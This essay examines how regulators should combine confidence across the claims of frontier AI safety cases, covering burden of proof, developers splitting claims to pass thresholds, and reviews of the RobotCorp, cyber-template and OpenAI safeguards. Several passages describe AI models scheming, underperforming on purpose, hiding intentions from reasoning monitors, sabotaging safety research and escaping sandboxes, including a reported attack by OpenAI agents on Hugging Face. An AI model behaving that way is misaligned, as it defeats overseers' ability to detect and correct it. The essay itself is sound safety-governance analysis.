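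Approvals become less reliable if developers submit weaker cases. If only a fifth of the claims are true, each claim in an approved case has a 0.80 probability of being true, and the probability that all three are true is about 0.51. Almost half of the approvals are then false, even though the tests and their error rates haven't changed. A regulator with a *K* of 3 should accept the approved cases in the table but reject these weaker ones.

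### How developers could exploit the rules

A developer that knows the rule can write its safety case to pass. If the threshold is a probability of 0.75 for each claim, the developer can get a claim at 0.70 approved by splitting it into two independent claims at 0.84. With enough independent pieces, almost any claim can pass. A claim at 0.50 needs three equal pieces, one at 0.30 needs five, and one at 0.10 needs nine. In the nine-piece example, the reviewer would find each piece considerably more likely to be true than false, and so would approve a safety case that is 90% likely to be false.

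A developer can similarly split up rival explanations. Suppose a model has a 0.60 probability of being dangerous and a 0.40 probability of being safe. If the developer divides the danger into six explanations at 0.10 each, perhaps by naming six ways a thief could reach the weights, its own explanation, that the model is safe, is four times as probable as any of them. A regulator who compared explanations one at a time would approve the model, and in 1,000 such cases would make 600 false approvals.

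A hostile reviewer could use the same trick against a developer. If a model is 80% likely to be safe, the reviewer could divide that 80% into eight accounts of 10% each, according to which safeguard stops which attack. A single account of danger at 20% would then be twice as probable as any of them. Comparing the total probability of safety with the total probability of danger prevents both abuses.

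The intersection-union test gives developers the opposite incentive, to combine claims, because each additional claim is another test to pass. In drug trials, companies sometimes combine several outcomes into one composite endpoint, which counts a patient as soon as any of them occurs. The FDA cites a trial that counted a doubling of serum creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function), end-stage kidney disease or death. Doublings made up 52% of the first events and deaths 29%. The FDA warns that a composite can mislead when a drug mainly affects the least important outcome, and says regulators should always examine the parts. An AI developer that combined all three routes into one security score could likewise hide a serious weakness against theft behind good results on the public service.

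Developers could also repeat a failed test. If a false claim has a 5% chance of passing each independent attempt, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. The FDA tells companies to specify all their endpoints and analyses in advance, and not to change the plan after they learn which patients received the drug. An AI regulator could require developers to register their claims and tests beforehand and to report every attempt.

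Under a whole-case threshold, developers might instead exaggerate how far their doubts overlap by claiming that a single flaw would defeat all their protections at once. In the three-route example, this could raise the joint probability from 0.612 to as much as 0.80. The regulator can respond by asking for evidence of the shared flaw, which it would want to know about anyway.

### Who should have to prove what

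Some evaluators assume that a model is safe unless they find evidence of danger. *Shifting the burden of proof*, an essay on AI evaluations, argues that developers should instead have to give a government or government-approved body evidence that their models are safe. Its main reasons are that the possible harm is far greater than the benefit of earlier deployment, that evaluators may be unable to detect some dangers, and that developers have more money, expertise and access than outside auditors. It compares this with medicine, where companies must make the case for their drugs before selling them.

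The burden of proof matters more when the standard is high. If the standard is 0.75 and the developer has to prove safety, the regulator refuses any case with confidence below 0.75. If the regulator has to prove danger, it can refuse only when the probability of danger is at least 0.75, which means confidence in the safety case is at most 0.25. When confidence is between 0.25 and 0.75, whoever has the burden loses. The three-route example, at 0.612, falls in that range, so 1,000 such cases produce 612 false refusals if the developer has the burden, or 388 false approvals if the regulator does.

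A regulator that has to prove danger to 0.75 approves cases at any confidence in safety above 0.25. That makes sense only if *K* is one third, meaning that a false refusal is three times as bad as a false approval. People who would put the burden of proof on regulators for dangerous models should be prepared to defend that figure or argue for a lower standard.

Putting the burden of proof on the regulator can also reverse the conjunction problem. Allen and Lively imagine a plaintiff who blames a product's design, its manufacture and its lack of warnings, each with a probability of 0.25. If these are independent, the probability that at least one accusation is true is 0.58, although each is probably false. They doubt that courts ever have the information to make this a real problem. But if three independent routes each had a 0.25 probability of being open, a regulator that had to prove a particular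 route was probably open would fail on all three, and would have to approve a model that probably had an open route.

Legal practice offers some support for making developers prove safety. Smith, in *Civil Liability and the 50%+ Standard of Proof*, says that people often justify putting the burden of proof on civil plaintiffs on the grounds that plaintiffs start the action or want to change the status quo. A developer that wants to release a new model is also asking for a change. Smith notes that in American product liability cases the producer has the initial burden, partly because it has far more of the relevant evidence. This reason is also strong for AI, because the developer holds the training records, security logs and customer data behind A, B and C.

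Opponents argue that nobody knows how to prove a model safe, so demanding proof amounts to banning AI development. *Shifting the burden of proof* acknowledges that it isn't yet clear what evidence would suffice, but argues that developers should have to work that out. The objection is serious if the regulator demands near certainty. With ten independent claims and a whole-case threshold of 0.99, each claim would need a confidence of about 0.999. But regulators can place the burden of proof on developers without requiring near certainty. Developers of weaker models can also argue that their models lack dangerous capabilities, and developers of stronger ones can ask for a narrower release.

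Another objection is that strict rules might hold back a careful developer while a careless one goes ahead. If this risk made a false refusal twice as harmful, a *K* of 3 would become 1.5, the threshold would fall to 0.60, and the three-route example would pass. A regulator should be wary of this argument because every developer can make it about the others. The argument is strongest when the regulator has no power over the competitor.

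Drug regulators face criticism both for keeping useful treatments from patients and for approving ineffective ones. A regulator that requires companies to prove their case should still count the people harmed when it refuses approval.

European law imposes a separate burden on the regulator. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, but any demands regulators make must be proportionate. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains that a measure must be suitable, meaning reasonably effective for a legitimate aim; necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure is equally effective; and balanced, meaning that its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

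A regulator can require the developer to prove that its model meets the safety standard and still have to justify the evidence it asks for. For instance, if a model recognises a test and behaves differently in it, demanding ten times as many runs of the same test might not be suitable, because the extra runs would add little information. Mougán and colleagues warn that regulators have no established methods for deciding when an evaluation is proportionate, which could leave the rules too weak or too burdensome.

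One way to judge the balance is to compare the expected costs of errors. In the three-route example with a *K* of 3, the regulator refuses, at an expected cost of 0.612 units. If an investigation could establish whether claim C is true, the regulator's decision would depend on the result. If C were true, confidence in the whole case would rise to 0.765 and the regulator would approve, at an expected cost of 0.235 × 3 = 0.705. If C were false, the regulator would refuse at no cost. Since C has a probability of 0.80, the expected cost with the investigation is 0.80 × 0.705 = 0.564. The investigation saves only 0.048 units, or about 5% of the cost of a false refusal.

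Investigating A alone would save nothing, because even if A were true, confidence would reach only 0.72 and the regulator would still refuse. Investigating A and C together would save about 0.41 units, since confidence would rise to 0.90 if both were true. Real investigations are never conclusive, so these figures are upper limits. On these numbers, a regulator could much more easily justify demanding expensive evidence about A and C together than cheap evidence about A alone.

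## How current safety cases and rules combine claims

A regulator can apply these rules only to a safety case that shows which claims it depends on and how confident its authors are in each. Two of the most detailed published examples for AI show the claims but not the confidence in each. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) explains how a developer could argue that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a draft case for RobotCorp, an invented company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people.

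The cyber template contains the claim about novel attacks that Feakins and colleagues criticized. An earlier team led by Stephen Barrett had expanded that claim and reached a confidence of 0.17 for one part.

### Ten claims behind one test result

The template's overall objective is to show that the AI system poses no unacceptable risk. It has a separate claim for each kind of risk, such as cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control. Goemans and colleagues develop only the claim about cyberattacks, which covers both conventional and novel attacks.

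For conventional attacks, the developer starts with the easiest ways a model might help an attacker. One is helping a technical non-expert find weaknesses in critical infrastructure at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Testers choose practice tasks that stand in for this scenario, run the model on them, and argue that its low score shows it lacks the ability.

A reviewer who follows one path through the template, with one scenario, one set of tasks and one kind of evaluation, reaches ten claims that must all be true, none of them true by definition. One is the test result. The others include the claims that the developer chose the right scenarios, that the tasks resemble real attacks, that the pass mark separates attackers of different skill, and that the model didn't underperform on purpose.

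Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true once the evidence supports it. They acknowledge that developers would have varying degrees of confidence in the claims, and suggest that later work assign probabilities and carry them up the structure. They also leave two of the ten claims as assumptions without evidence. One is that the developer has identified every relevant aspect of the practice tasks. The other is that the developer has identified every important reason why a test might understate a model's ability. A reviewer who accepts the template as written gives both assumptions a probability of 1.

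Some of the claims also share evidence. Goemans and colleagues use further training on correct solutions to show both that the testers tried hard enough and that the model wasn't hiding its ability. If the testers' example solutions are poor, both claims lose support, so treating the claims as independent would probably make the case look slightly worse than it is.

Goemans and colleagues gave the template a qualitative threshold instead of a numerical one because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical risk threshold for frontier AI, and that using one would suggest more rigour than the evidence has. That is a good reason for not stating a precise rate of harm, but a weaker one for leaving out a level of confidence, since a reviewer who decides that the evidence is good enough has already applied some threshold.

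### Adding risks and adding doubts

Goemans and colleagues recognize that several acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. They include a side-claim that the developer has identified all the major kinds of risk and that the total risk is acceptable. They expect outside assessors, including government bodies, to help establish this.

The side-claim is about the amount of harm, while the conjunction problem is about doubt. If three kinds of risk each had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the total would be about 3 in 100,000, which the developer could compare with a limit. A reviewer who was 0.90 confident in each of those three figures could still have up to 0.30 doubt that all of them were right. A safety case needs to keep both the total risk and the total doubt low.

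Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, begin their own example with the goal that a frontier AI system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact. They support it by examining two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under observation while pursuing other goals, and the capability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They describe these as two of many possible hazards, so controlling both would not establish the overall goal. A complete version would need something like the side-claim in the cyber template.

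For each hazard, they argue from controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. This addresses their complaint that AI developers write safety cases too late. They also object to a proposal to write separate safety cases for separate stages, such as initial training, because the stages affect one another. The conjunction problem is another reason to be wary of that proposal.

Feakins and colleagues don't say whether strong controls at one stage can make up for weak ones at another. The answer probably depends on how much each control achieves. If developers could remove all dangerous knowledge from the training data, later safeguards against weapons misuse would be extra protection. Feakins and colleagues think the amount of data makes this impossible. In their example, the developer therefore trains the model on human feedback, adds training in reasoning about safety rules, and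 then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

To judge that remaining risk, they propose the principle from British safety regulation that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under it, a developer may stop reducing a risk when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. They chose it partly because an existential catastrophe seems infinitely bad, so even a negligible chance of one would dominate any risk assessment. The principle doesn't solve that problem, because no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. It can help once someone has put a finite value on the catastrophe, but it still doesn't determine how sure a reviewer must be that the remaining risk is as small as the developer claims.

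### What "either" and "both" mean

The cyber template has two sets of tasks, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. Goemans and colleagues consider the tasks adequate if the model's "failure to perform above the threshold in either task suite" shows that the scenario is of no concern. This could mean that the model must fail both sets, or that failing one is enough. Elsewhere they write that the results should collectively show the model's inability, which suggests that it must fail both.

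If a reviewer is 0.85 confident that the model lacks each skill, and the claims are independent, the probability that it lacks both is about 0.72, and the probability that it lacks at least one is about 0.98. Requiring a safety case to show that the model lacks both seems safer, because an attacker can exploit a vulnerability that somebody else has already found and published.

The word "both" causes similar trouble in a Google DeepMind safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend. RobotCorp's imaginary safety team hoped to reuse the case because the agent runs on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. In RobotCorp's version, an AI needs both stealth equal to that of the best humans and basic awareness of its own situation to cause unacceptable harm by scheming, and the model "does not have both". If harm requires both abilities, it is enough for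 the model to lack one, so the claims "it lacks stealth" and "it lacks awareness" are alternatives. The claim that harm requires both abilities must still be true.

Suppose a reviewer is 0.90 confident that the model lacks the first ability, 0.90 confident that it lacks the second, and 0.80 confident that harm requires both. If the three claims are independent, the probability that the model lacks at least one ability is 0.99, and confidence in the whole argument is 0.99 × 0.80, or about 0.79. Better tests of stealth could raise this to at most 0.80, because almost all the doubt is about whether harm requires both abilities.

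Barrett and colleagues list serious reasons to doubt that claim. An AI might not need stealth if it can act faster than its overseers can respond. It might also cause harm without understanding its situation. The claims about stealth and awareness are also supported by the same testing method. If an error in that method would make both claims false, the probability that the model lacks at least one ability falls to 0.90, and confidence in the argument falls to 0.72.

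Google DeepMind's case had another necessary claim that didn't transfer to RobotCorp. The case's conclusion covered use inside Google and assumed Google's oversight, which a customer who buys the model doesn't get. The level of harm was also different. Barrett and colleagues take the case's "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, a hundred times the $10 million loss that RobotCorp considers unacceptable. They recommend that AI companies give customers safety cases for the model as a component, with the conditions under which each claim holds, as suppliers in other safety-critical industries already do.

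### RobotCorp's limit of 1 in 10,000

RobotCorp's top-level claim is that its coding agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means the $10 million loss, or any death or more than one casualty over the lifetime of products that contain the agent's code. Barrett and colleagues divide the limit among three causes.

| Cause of harm | Limit for three months | How far the argument goes |
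|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Left to another safety case |
| The agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | Left to another safety case |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Partly written |
| Total | 1 in 10,000 | |

Aircraft engineers use this method to divide a permitted failure rate. The limits add up to the right total only if every way of causing harm belongs to one of the branches. When harm has several causes, Barrett and colleagues assign it to the dominant one, but they acknowledge that they haven't tested this rule on mixed cases. If an outsider tricks the agent into a mistake, for example, the people writing the two branches might both count the resulting harm, which would only make the total too cautious, or each might leave it to the other, and the total would omit it.

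The division has a problem at a lower level. Scheming might cause harm through the product code or through the company's other systems, such as its finances. The claim about product code has a limit of 1 in 40,000, the whole allowance for scheming, which leaves nothing for the other systems. If those also had a limit of 1 in 40,000, the overall total would rise to 1 in 8,000. This conflict is easy to miss because each limit looks reasonable on its own. Barrett and colleagues say that they haven't yet set the allocations at this level, so the conflict may disappear in a later draft.

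All these figures are failure rates, not a reviewer's confidence. Barrett and colleagues say the case's unresolved defects include the lack of a confidence assessment and of any derivation for the limit of 1 in 10,000. The missing confidence assessment could matter more than the choice of limit. Suppose a reviewer is 0.95 confident in the claim about scheming and thinks that, if it is false, the chance of unacceptable harm is 1 in 100. The 0.05 doubt then contributes a risk of 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000, which is five times the limit for the whole case.

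The limit is also less strict than it looks because it covers only three months. If RobotCorp renewed the claim every quarter and the risk was at the limit each time, the chance of unacceptable harm from using the agent for a year would be about 1 in 2,500.

### Layers and the controls inside them

RobotCorp's argument about scheming through product code has three parts. The agent may lack the ability to scheme, reviewers and software tools may stop harmful code before it enters the product, and physical limits on the robot may prevent injury if the code gets through. Barrett and colleagues call these parts "confidence building" and say they have not yet justified how the parts together achieve 1 in 40,000. They also expect to delete the part that claims the agent is unable to scheme.

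The other two parts work as layers, at least against physical injury. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 10 chance of attempting sabotage during the three months. Oversight misses 1 attempt in 100, and the physical limits fail to stop 1 in 100 of those it misses. The chance of injury is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, which is within the limit. If every attempt that gets past oversight also defeats the physical limits, the chance is 1 in 1,000, or 40 times the limit. Physical limits on a robot would also do little to prevent a $10 million loss in which nobody was hurt.

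The oversight layer consists of five controls:

- The system blocks code that doesn't match an approved requirement.
- Several tools with different blind spots check each change, on systems the agent can't alter.
- Another analysis looks for sabotage spread over many small changes.
- Two people review safety-relevant code, at first without seeing the agent's explanation of it.
- After confirmed scheming, the company suspends the agent and quarantines its code.

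Barrett and colleagues group these into four properties that they call "jointly sufficient", meaning that together they are enough to establish the claim about oversight. Joint sufficiency alone doesn't make each property necessary, because one very good control might make another redundant. But Barrett and colleagues add that the argument holds when each property reaches its own target and no two share a cause of failure. The argument as written therefore requires a reviewer to check each property separately and to check that they are independent.

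They give no target for how much harmful code the controls should catch, and list all the supporting evidence as still to be gathered. They also rate the doubt about shared failures as serious and unresolved. The agent might cause such a failure by helping to write the tools that check its code, because they could then all miss the same kind of sabotage. When RobotCorp assesses how diverse the tools are, it therefore doesn't count any that the agent worked on. This rule is sensible, and reviewers could also apply it to AI-written tests and AI graders.

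OpenAI's September 2026 post on safety cases for training also has three parts: alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. They don't cover deployment, so meeting them would not establish claims like A, B and C in the three-route example.

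For alignment training, OpenAI recommends removing flawed tasks that reward cheating and penalising models that exploit their test environments. For containment, it recommends attacking its own sandboxes, the isolated systems where models train, to find ways a model could escape. Monitoring includes a live alert system that can pause a training run before harm occurs. The Indian Express also reports that developers should track whether models recognise tests and set "blocking thresholds". Such a threshold works like a minimum standard for one claim.

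OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the protections as layers, so that if one fails, others can prevent harm, limit it or raise an alarm. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. Alignment and controls on the wider system become more important as the model gains access to people and tools. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, and the model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

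This is a judgement about the whole set of protections, so it avoids the main fault of approving each one separately. But "sufficient" is as ambiguous as "plausible" and could mean a confidence of 0.75 or 0.9999.

OpenAI has good reason not to depend on one layer. In July 2026 its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI concluded that sandboxing alone can't contain highly capable models. The remaining layers may still share weaknesses. Monitors work better when a model writes down its intentions in its reasoning. If a model learned to leave them out, both monitoring and any evidence of alignment drawn from that reasoning would become less reliable. To try to prevent this, OpenAI advises keeping automated graders from seeing the reasoning during training, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide its intentions.

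### Who accepts the case

In RobotCorp's case, the head of product development makes a decision meant to speed up product development. An outside regulator would probably worry about this arrangement, but the stakes fell as the decision changed during the exercise. Barrett and colleagues first considered using Gemini 2.5 throughout the company, then only a coding agent for the product team, and finally only whether to keep funding work on the controls. They don't argue that the agent is safe to deploy now.

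They also require the decision-maker who accepts a safety case to claim, in writing, sufficient understanding of four things: the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision, and the reasons for considering that decision instead of another. All four are necessary. For example, a manager could understand the agent and its safety case perfectly but not have asked whether better training for human programmers would achieve the same productivity.

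In the proposed practical tests, an expert might hide an error in the safety case for the manager to find, or change one assumption and ask which claims would fail. The manager also keeps a list of things they don't understand and records whether the decision depends on each one. This would help when the claims must all be true, because the manager has to identify which claims could overturn the decision. The team designed these tests during a 12-week exercise but didn't run them, so nobody yet knows whether they work.

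Understanding can also pass through several people. Barrett and colleagues imagine a chief executive who relies on a chief technology officer, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. If each has an independent 0.90 chance of being right to rely on the next, the chance that all three are right is about 0.73, so the chief executive can't simply adopt the engineers' confidence in the system.

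OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether protections are sufficient, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions. The company also has legal duties, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a single process for complying with both California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act. The framework uses "systemic risk" for both the catastrophic risks in the California law and the systemic risks in the European one. A reviewer who reads that systemic risk is acceptable has to check the claim against each law's definition, because meeting one doesn't guarantee meeting the other.

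### A standard of 0.25% for everything

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers a much stricter test, which he calls a high-assurance safety case. A company would have to argue thoroughly that its total contribution to existential risk, over its whole lifetime, was below about 0.25%, a limit that applies to the case as a whole. He gives companies less than a 20% chance of producing such a case if, within four years, they build AI that outperforms top human experts at almost any work that can be done remotely.

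His argument depends on several requirements that a company must meet together. It has to protect the model's weights against the most determined operations of the most capable states, which he thinks no company is likely to manage in that time. It also has to deal with scheming by the AI and prevent people, especially insiders, from using the AI to seize power.

On scheming, Greenblatt imagines that the model's design, its behaviour and experiments on similar models all turn out favourably, which he thinks has about a 15% chance. Even then, he might give scheming a probability of about 3%. To lower that to 0.25%, the company would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 13 to 1. The table shows how far evidence of different strengths would reduce the 3%.

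| Likelihood ratio in favour of safety | Remaining probability |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| 4 to 1 | 0.77% |
| 10 to 1 | 0.31% |
| 13 to 1 | 0.24% |

The extra evidence could show that the model isn't scheming, or that the company's controls would stop it if it were. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that no company could use controls to reduce the risk tenfold without becoming uncompetitive. A tenfold reduction would still leave the risk slightly above the target.

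His calculation is lenient in one way, because it assigns the whole 0.25% to scheming. If the company divided the allowance equally among scheming, theft of the weights and seizure of power by insiders, each would get about 0.083%. Reducing the risk of scheming from 3% to that level would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 37 to 1.

More safety research might produce stronger evidence, and earlier AI systems could do some of it. Greenblatt estimates that they might add the equivalent of six years of research. But about five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need their own safety cases, because they might sabotage the research. The later safety case would then also depend on the claim that they hadn't sabotaged it.

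He also distinguishes between a system being safe and anyone being able to show that it is. Suppose 800 of 1,000 advanced systems would be safe and 200 would not, but reviewers can't tell which are which. They would give each system an 80% chance of being safe, so none could pass a test that required 99.75% confidence. The reviewers would make 800 false refusals to avoid 200 false approvals. The 99.75% threshold makes sense if a false approval is about 399 times as bad as a false refusal, which isn't an extreme ratio when a false approval could end in human extinction.

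The 3% is one researcher's judgement, and others might reasonably choose a lower figure. Greenblatt notes that even experts two to four times as optimistic couldn't confidently rule out scheming. But if they started from 0.75%, they would need a further likelihood ratio of only about 3 to 1, which seems much more attainable. The conclusion about scheming therefore depends heavily on a starting figure that nobody can check. His argument about theft doesn't depend on that figure.

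A developer can also make a smaller claim. RobotCorp's team couldn't defend general use of its agent, so they narrowed the use and then the decision. A company with a very powerful model might similarly keep it offline or restrict it to a few tasks. This would help less with Greenblatt's scenario than with RobotCorp's, because a thief could still steal a model used only internally.

Greenblatt doesn't expect companies to stop when they can't make a high-assurance case. A pause of many years would ruin a company's competitive position, and he thinks a company more responsible than its rivals often shouldn't pause alone. He expected delays for safety to be short. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 partly fits his expectations. In August, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment, while its largest planned training run remained on hold until it had validated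 its safeguards. By November it had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for more time to meet its safety standards. These delays are far shorter than the pause Greenblatt considers, but they show that a company will sometimes hold back its own model even when doing so sets it back considerably.

His prediction about companies is not an objection to the standard. If no developer can show that the risk is below 0.25%, a regulator with the power to refuse models could refuse them for that reason. Greenblatt has argued separately that companies should concentrate on reporting risks instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already requires developers to collect evidence about risk throughout development. If they are right, the two approaches would differ mainly in what happens when the evidence falls short, because a company can report a high risk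 without anyone having to refuse the model.

A regulator could instead relax the limit. Greenblatt thinks a safety case for a 5% limit would be more achievable, although it would probably need the same security against theft. Using 5% as a confidence threshold implies that a false approval is only 19 times as bad as a false refusal, which is hard to defend when a false approval could kill most people and a false refusal delays a product.
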